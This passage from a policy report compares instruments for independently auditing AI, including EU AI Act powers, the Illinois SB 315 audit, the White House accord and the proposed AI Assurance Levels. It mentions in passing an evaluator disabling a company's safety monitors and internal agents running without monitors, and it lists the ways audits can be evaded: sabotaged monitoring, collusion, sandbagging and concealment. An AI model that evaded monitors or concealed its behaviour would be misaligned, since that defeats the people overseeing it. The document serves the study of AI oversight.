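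Source code was the right thing to ask for in the Toyota and Volkswagen cases, but it is much less useful for a learned component because it does not show what the weights do. Annex VII expressly mentions the trained model and its parameters, but Article 74's provision on source code does not. An authority could argue that the weights count as part of the code or that its general powers to obtain information cover them, but a provider could dispute this.

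### Examining general-purpose models in the EU

The Commission and its AI Office hold the powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work and can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

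That wording seems broad enough to cover white-box access, although the article doesn't mention weights. The Commission must state its reasons and set a deadline, and the AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, because the June deferral applied to high-risk systems.

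Article 92 doesn't guarantee that anyone outside a company will examine a given model, because the AI Office decides when to use it. The EU's voluntary code of practice makes outside examination more routine. Signatories with models that pose systemic risk agree to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they make a genuine effort to find qualified evaluators and fail. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

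The code also covers the period after release. Signatories promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions, to the models' written reasoning, and to versions with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. They also promise not to take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the agreed rules, which would remove one of the fears that auditors reported in the 2022 survey. But each signatory writes its own criteria for choosing evaluators. A company can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that it complies with the Act.

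Some countries outside the EU and the United States also mandate outside review. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, describes a Vietnamese law that requires conformity assessments, audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before use and after significant changes. Cooley also compares AI audits with the independent audits that the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for under the EU's Digital Services Act.

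### State laws in the United States

California was the first US state to regulate frontier developers, meaning companies that train the largest general models. Its law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require outside evaluation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act doesn't require audits either, according to the law firm Cooley.

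Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company that first meets the definition after that has 90 days before its audit duty begins.

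The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, sets out the audit in some detail:

- **Competence.** The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The text does not require a licence or accreditation.
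- **Independence.** Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results.
- **Access.** The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.
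- **Report.** The auditor says whether the developer has substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The report also names the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used, and the lead auditor signs it.
- **Publication.** The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why.

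The secure-room rules resemble those in the Toyota reviews. The reporting rules would have helped readers of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues studied, most of which didn't state the examiners' resources or access.

The auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects its weights and manages risks from using its models internally, but the company decides what counts as too dangerous, so one with undemanding thresholds could pass. The company must also describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. This duty is separate from the audit, and the law does not specify how deep those assessments must go. The audit provision gives the auditor "materials" but no express right to query a model or examine its activations, although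 an auditor could argue that some of this is reasonably necessary.

A compliance audit can still uncover a lot. If a company claims in its framework that monitors cover all internal agents, an auditor with access to the records might find the cybersecurity tests at OpenAI that lacked some of those monitors. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between policy and practice, and advises them to review how legal privilege applies to the audit process. For the public, finding such gaps is a large part of an audit's purpose. If companies put too much behind legal privilege, auditors will find fewer gaps.

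The engrossed text sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Illinois attorney general can sue for them. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity or the loss of a customer may be a stronger deterrent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have in practice set a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states.

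### The proposed FRONTIER Act

If passed, the federal FRONTIER Act could replace some of this. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, and went to two committees the same day. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

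The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), describes a published framework and an annual independent compliance audit similar to those in Illinois, but the framework would have to meet federal minimum requirements, so a company would have less freedom to set itself easy targets. An unofficial summary, PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, adds that the independent verifiers would need a licence and that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, says in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that it would apply only to a "handful of companies".

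The engrossed text of the Illinois bill would let a developer satisfy the state's requirements by complying with a future federal law, as long as that law's requirements for independent audits and incident reports are at least as strict as the state's.

### The White House accord

For now, the federal government relies on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company should have:

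- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalties for violations. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

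The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to the White House, quoted in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company would set up an internal team and appoint an outside auditor by the end of 2026, both "to monitor model safety". The companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

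The deadline for hiring auditors thus falls a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor can use the time to learn how the company works, and might improve the standards by commenting on drafts. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later be checking some of its own work. The December statement also describes the job differently from the accord. Assessing whether controls work means examining an organisation, while monitoring model safety suggests ongoing tests of the models, which would require different skills and much more access. Each company can apparently settle this in its contract with the auditor.

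### Auditors' objections and the case for accreditation

Professional auditors soon criticised the accord for not saying who can carry out assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that it does not define what qualifications assessors need, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her examples include a firm reviewing controls it helped to design, and customers mistaking a favourable report on part of a system for approval of the whole. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent checks on assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation.

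Schellman, the company Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A commentary by Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar complaint. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) acknowledges that auditors have an interest in a credible market, which protects the public but also protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't."

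Their criticism of the accord is still right. The accord calls the auditor independent without defining independence, and New York's experience shows how much auditors' methods can vary when the rules don't specify them. It is less clear that existing forms of accreditation would fix this. An accredited certifier has shown that it can audit management systems, but METR needed a different skill to disable Anthropic's monitors. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack some of the other's knowledge. Requiring existing accreditations could exclude small technical groups that have found serious flaws. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of an earlier US government agency report, warned that overly strict credentials "could artificially constrain the supply of evaluators".

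Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation designed for frontier AI, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. A group could then qualify to test models without also qualifying in, say, corporate governance. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", similar to the US board that inspects financial auditors. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

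Some firms already combine the two kinds of work. Desai describes a joint service from the US accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC that pairs SOC 2, a common type of report on a company's security and related controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests are better than a yearly visit, but they could still miss short-lived problems. Of the three changes that harmed Claude Code in 2026, two lasted less than three weeks and the other lasted about five.

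### Four levels of assurance

None of these laws specifies how confident an auditor must be. Financial auditors state their confidence as either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues suggest four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier companies. AALs measure how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion, whereas the access levels AL1 to AL3 described earlier concern what the examiner can see. A high AAL means that the conclusion is reliable, even if the conclusion is that a company's safeguards are very poor.

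| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to systems | API access to several versions, with filters on or off; written reasoning and word probabilities | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of computing power | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; weights, training data and hardware |
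| Access to the organisation | Written statements; a few key staff | Incident records, decisions and staff from several departments | Any system, process or decision | Several separate audit teams; inspections at short notice |
| What auditors can find | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Careless practice; selective reporting of good test results | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
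| What they can miss | Any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware | Entirely new ways to evade checks |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are loose estimates, as Brundage and colleagues say themselves.

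The main difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is that auditors move from trusting what the company says to checking it. At AAL-1, they run their own tests on one system but largely accept the company's account of everything else. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, compare written policies with what staff actually did, look for sandbagging, and use statistical methods to check that customers get the model they examined. The auditors would be accredited and disclose their terms, and they would need enough other clients that no single company could ruin them.

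AAL-3 extends the audit to everything the company does. Automated systems would watch for changes in the models and account for all the company's computing power, so the company could not easily train a large model in secret. Someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit, and an oversight body could inspect the audit itself. But Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical reader would not rely on AAL-3 where the stakes were extremely high.

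AAL-4 is for readers who assume that a company or government will cheat if it can. It is modeled on arms control and could be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Audits at this level would use hardware attestation, and examiners would destroy some chips to check them for tampering. The audit teams would use separate technology and suppliers so that a single failure would not affect them all, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power.

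In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, given some investment. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant spending. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI went deeper than AAL-1 in places, but neither was long or broad enough for AAL-2.

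The Illinois audit doesn't match any one level. It covers the organisation's controls, which is closer to AAL-2, but an auditor could probably complete it without testing a model, which even AAL-1 requires. It could not reach AAL-3 while the audited company pays the fee. A company may buy a more thorough audit than the law requires, and a customer or insurer could insist on one.

### The instruments compared

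The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Object examined | Access granted | Permitted examiner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, with 42006 for certifiers | An organisation's procedures | Documents, records and staff, by contract | A certification body, which can seek accreditation | In use; voluntary |
| IEEE 7001 | A product's transparency | Depends on the level chosen for each group | Not restricted | In use; voluntary |
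| UL 4600 | The safety argument for an autonomous product | The argument and its evidence | An assessor independent of the product team | In use; voluntary |
| EU AI Act, internal control | A high-risk product and its provider's procedures | No outside access | The provider itself | Duties begin 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Annex VII | The same | Documents and data; the trained model as a last resort | A notified body | Duties begin 2 December 2027 |
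| EU AI Act, Article 74 | A high-risk product | Documents and data; source code on two conditions | A market surveillance authority | Useful mainly once the high-risk duties begin |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | A general-purpose model | An API or other technical means, including source code | The AI Office or experts whom the Commission appoints | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Enough for the evaluation; free access for some evaluators after release | Qualified independent evaluators, whom the company chooses | In use; voluntary |
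| California SB 53 | A frontier developer's procedures and disclosures | None for outside auditors | No outside examiner required | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A frontier developer's compliance with the law and its own framework | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Audits begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | A frontier developer's compliance | None unless Congress passes it | Licensed independent verifiers, according to PolicyRisk | Bill before House committees |
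| White House accord | A company's internal controls | Left to each company's contract | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, with no stated qualifications | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026, control standards by 31 January 2027; no penalties |
| AI Assurance Levels | A frontier company and its systems | From an API at AAL-1 to all infrastructure at AAL-4 | Evaluation organisations, with accreditation from AAL-2 upwards | Proposal |
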